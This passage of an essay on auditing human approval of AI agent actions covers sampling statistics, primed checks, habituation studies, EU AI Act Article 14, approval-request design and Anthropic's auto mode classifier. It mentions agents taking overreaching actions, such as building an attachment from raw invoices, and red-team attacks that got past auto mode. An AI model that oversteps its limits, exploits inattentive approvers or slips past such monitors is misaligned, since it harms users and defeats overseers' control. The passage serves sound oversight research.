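Suppose an organisation randomly selects 20 approvers and 10 requests from each. The log shows that they approved all 200 requests, so the documented rate is 100%. After the roundtable, the observed results are:

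| Code | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 50% |
| Partial | 60 | 30% |
| None | 30 | 15% |
| After execution | 10 | 5% |

The observed rate of full checks is 50%. If one person's approvals resemble each other with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the 200 requests are about as informative as 71 independent ones. The 95% interval is then

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 71) ≈ 50% ± 12 points,

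or roughly 38% to 62%. Treating the requests as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 43% to 57%.

Excluding primed checks could lower the rate considerably. If the agent's summary was already on the screen in 70 of the 100 full checks, only 30 of the 200 requests (15%) had an unprimed full check. The organisation should publish both rates, since a reader who sees only the 50% might assume that the checks were independent.

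The organisation can claim that its approval log overstates how much checking happens. It can also say that approvers fully checked about half of the 200 sampled requests, and that it found no check before the action ran for 40 of them (20%). If being recorded made people more careful, the usual rate of full checks is probably below 50%.

If an audit finds that half of the agent's actions were not fully checked, this does not show that half were unsafe, because an unchecked action can be harmless. It also does not show that full checks catch dangerous actions. Testing that would require planted errors. The results are too imprecise to judge individuals, since someone who fully checked 5 of their 10 requests could have a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

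The organisation also needs to be cautious about claiming improvement. If a second audit of the same size found a full-check rate of 60%, the difference could easily be due to chance. The rate would have to rise by about 16 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Objections to borrowing from cockpits and wards

Most cockpit checklist items have a known right answer. If the flaps should be at 11 degrees, an observer can read the indicator and see whether the pilot responded correctly. When an agent asks to install a package that would save an hour but that the organisation would then have to maintain, there may be no right answer, and two careful approvers could disagree.

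This is a good reason not to score approvers on whether they decided correctly, but a weaker objection to recording whether they looked at the evidence, since both would need to know which package the agent wanted to install. Nursing is a closer comparison than flying, because nurses who check chemotherapy often have to judge whether an order is plausible. Even so, a written list can't cover everything an expert would think to look at, and someone could complete every item and still miss an unusual danger.

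Reading is a more serious problem because it often leaves no visible sign. A recording can show that an approver opened a script and scrolled to the end, but a short command is fully visible in the request, so there is nothing to open or scroll. An approver who spends five seconds reading it carefully looks the same as one who spends five seconds thinking about something else. Approval time is useful mainly when it is very short. Nobody can read a 200-line script in two seconds, but a long delay may mean only that the approver was doing something else.

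Coders therefore need to record "cannot tell" whenever they cannot classify a request, even though this makes the result less precise. If they could not classify 40 of 200 requests and found full checks for 80 of the others, the full-check rate in the sample could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on what happened in those 40 cases and before allowing for sampling error. Eye tracking could narrow this range, but it is more intrusive.

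The agent's summary makes independence hard to define. The Sydney standard treated a check as primed if even one detail was shared. By that standard almost every approval is primed, because the approver has to see the agent's proposed command to judge it. A more useful distinction is between the exact command and the agent's explanation of why it is safe. But if both appear in the same box, a screen recording does not show which the approver read first.

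Designers could hide the explanation until the approver has recorded an initial decision, which Mitchell and colleagues call a pre-commitment mechanism. This would make priming easier to prevent and measure. But it would also change how approvers work, so the audit would no longer describe how people usually approve requests.

Finally, an approver may need to know the long series of steps behind a request to recognize that it is dangerous. A pilot can check the flaps without knowing how the previous flight went, but an approver who sees only the request to send report.csv does not know that the agent filled the file with raw invoices. An audit that treats each request in isolation would count that approver's check as complete.

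### Recent proposals for evaluating approval

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard record of what each agent at a bank may do and how well its controls work. The draft places an agent in tier T2 if a person approves every material action and can see exactly what it will affect. Having software that asks for approval is not enough to qualify. If the logs show that people approve actions reflexively, the agent belongs in T3, the tier for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help when uncertain.

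This way, a poor result describes the agent's real autonomy instead of faulting the approver. It also gives the bank a reason to act, because an autonomy limit it set for T2 may not be safe for an agent that is effectively running at T3.

As evidence for T2, Hsu and colleagues ask how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, whether requests show the affected resource and the consequences, and how good a sample of reviews is. They also recommend planting incorrect but harmless proposals, which the software blocks if someone approves them. Session review could supply the sample of reviews.

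Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for review times that do not increase as the agent's work becomes more complex. They also propose tracking whether approvers seek more information when the stakes rise, which is close to what the coding form records. But they warn that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Approvers who know that fast clicks count against them can wait before clicking.

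Review times can mislead an auditor even when nobody manipulates them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Yet the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the code spent most of that time waiting in a queue. An auditor who took the longer delay as a sign of greater care would have missed the decline in comments.

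The researchers consider habit the most likely explanation for the overall pattern, partly because approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. But they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so reviewers may have approved more of it because it had improved. The reviewers were also judging finished code, which may be quite different from allowing a command to run.

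Yu and colleagues recommend a second inspection when one reviewer approves many submissions in a row. This rule would need adjusting for permission requests, because most are harmless. If 3% of requests should be refused, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row (0.97<sup>50</sup>). Long streaks may be useful for choosing which sessions to review, but they are poor evidence of carelessness.

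### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust automation too much, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

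*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the duties in Article 14 apply only to agents that Article 6 of the Act classifies as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants could qualify, while one that repairs a failing software test usually would not.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

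Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and so seems to require a person to take part in the decision. Under Article 14, someone who monitors a system and can really intervene may provide better protection than someone who approves everything out of habit. An organisation could therefore still comply after removing approval requests, and keeping them does not guarantee compliance.

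An observational audit could help show whether oversight works in practice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for an organisation, such as who is responsible for oversight and whether overseers have training or documentation to help them recognise unsuitable data. The organisation in the worked audit might answer both questions well from its documents while half its approvals lacked a full check.

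But a high observed rate would not prove compliance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, defines effective oversight as something that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". Observing that people looked at the right files does not show that they prevented harm.

### Responding to a poor result

An organisation can use the codes to choose a response. If people skip checks mainly on trivial actions, the organisation may be asking for too many approvals. If most checks are partial, the missing evidence may be hard to find, which better approval requests could fix. If approvers ignore evidence that is already in front of them, redesigning the requests is less likely to help.

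Asking for fewer approvals would give people more time for each one. Users may otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes some who avoid this by turning requests off and accepting the risk. An organisation could safely stop asking for approval of actions that are easy to reverse and that approvers almost never have reason to refuse.

However, the evidence does not show that people judge the remaining requests better. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used them stopped fewer overreaching actions than people who were asked to approve each action separately. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

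The evidence for redesigning approval requests is stronger. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of an approval request, with 20 volunteers using each. Half of the requests broke a limit the user had set.

| Version of the request | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
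| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and links to the steps that show this. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

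The best version also took twice as long as the short description, and participants found it more demanding. For someone who answers 100 requests a day, the extra time would be about 28 minutes. Approvers in a hurry might stop reading it, particularly if far fewer than half of their requests were unsafe. The statement also has to be correct, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that detects such consequences, it missed 13 of 120 violations. An approver who trusted its summary could easily miss them too.

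In an independent review, a second person would check the action without seeing the first person's decision or the agent's explanation. In the March 2026 nursing trial, independent double-checks found more errors than single checks. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating the roles so that the reviewer does not benefit from the action going ahead. Unlike a colleague on another team, a developer with a deadline has a reason to approve a risky shortcut.

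As in Sydney, however, a rule that requires independent checks may have little effect on what people do. A second review also takes time. Software could enforce independence by hiding the first reviewer's decision, but it could not make the second reviewer pay attention. Independent review is most practical for a small number of irreversible actions. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers, but they did not test this, and a newcomer may not know the project well enough to notice a problem.

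### Replacing the human check

An organisation can also have software do the checking. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another default. It remained optional for large organisations on the Enterprise plan. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

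The case for this change is that software can examine every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Auto mode also ignores users' standing permissions that are broad enough to let any code run, which closes a gap left by approval requests.

The same experiment suggests that an inattentive human adds little to auto mode. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers refused only 6 (5%) of those. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, so the two tended to miss the same ones. Blocking a command whenever either refused it would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. More careful approvers might have added much more.

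However, most of the evidence comes from the company that sells the product, and a weakness in the software could affect every user at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks designed to get past it. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. This shows that a determined attacker can still succeed, but it doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

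Claude Code can still return to asking the user for approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Those users will have had little recent practice at reviewing actions, and the software will have repeatedly found problems in their sessions. An organisation that adopts auto mode should therefore include as many of these sessions as it can in its next audit.
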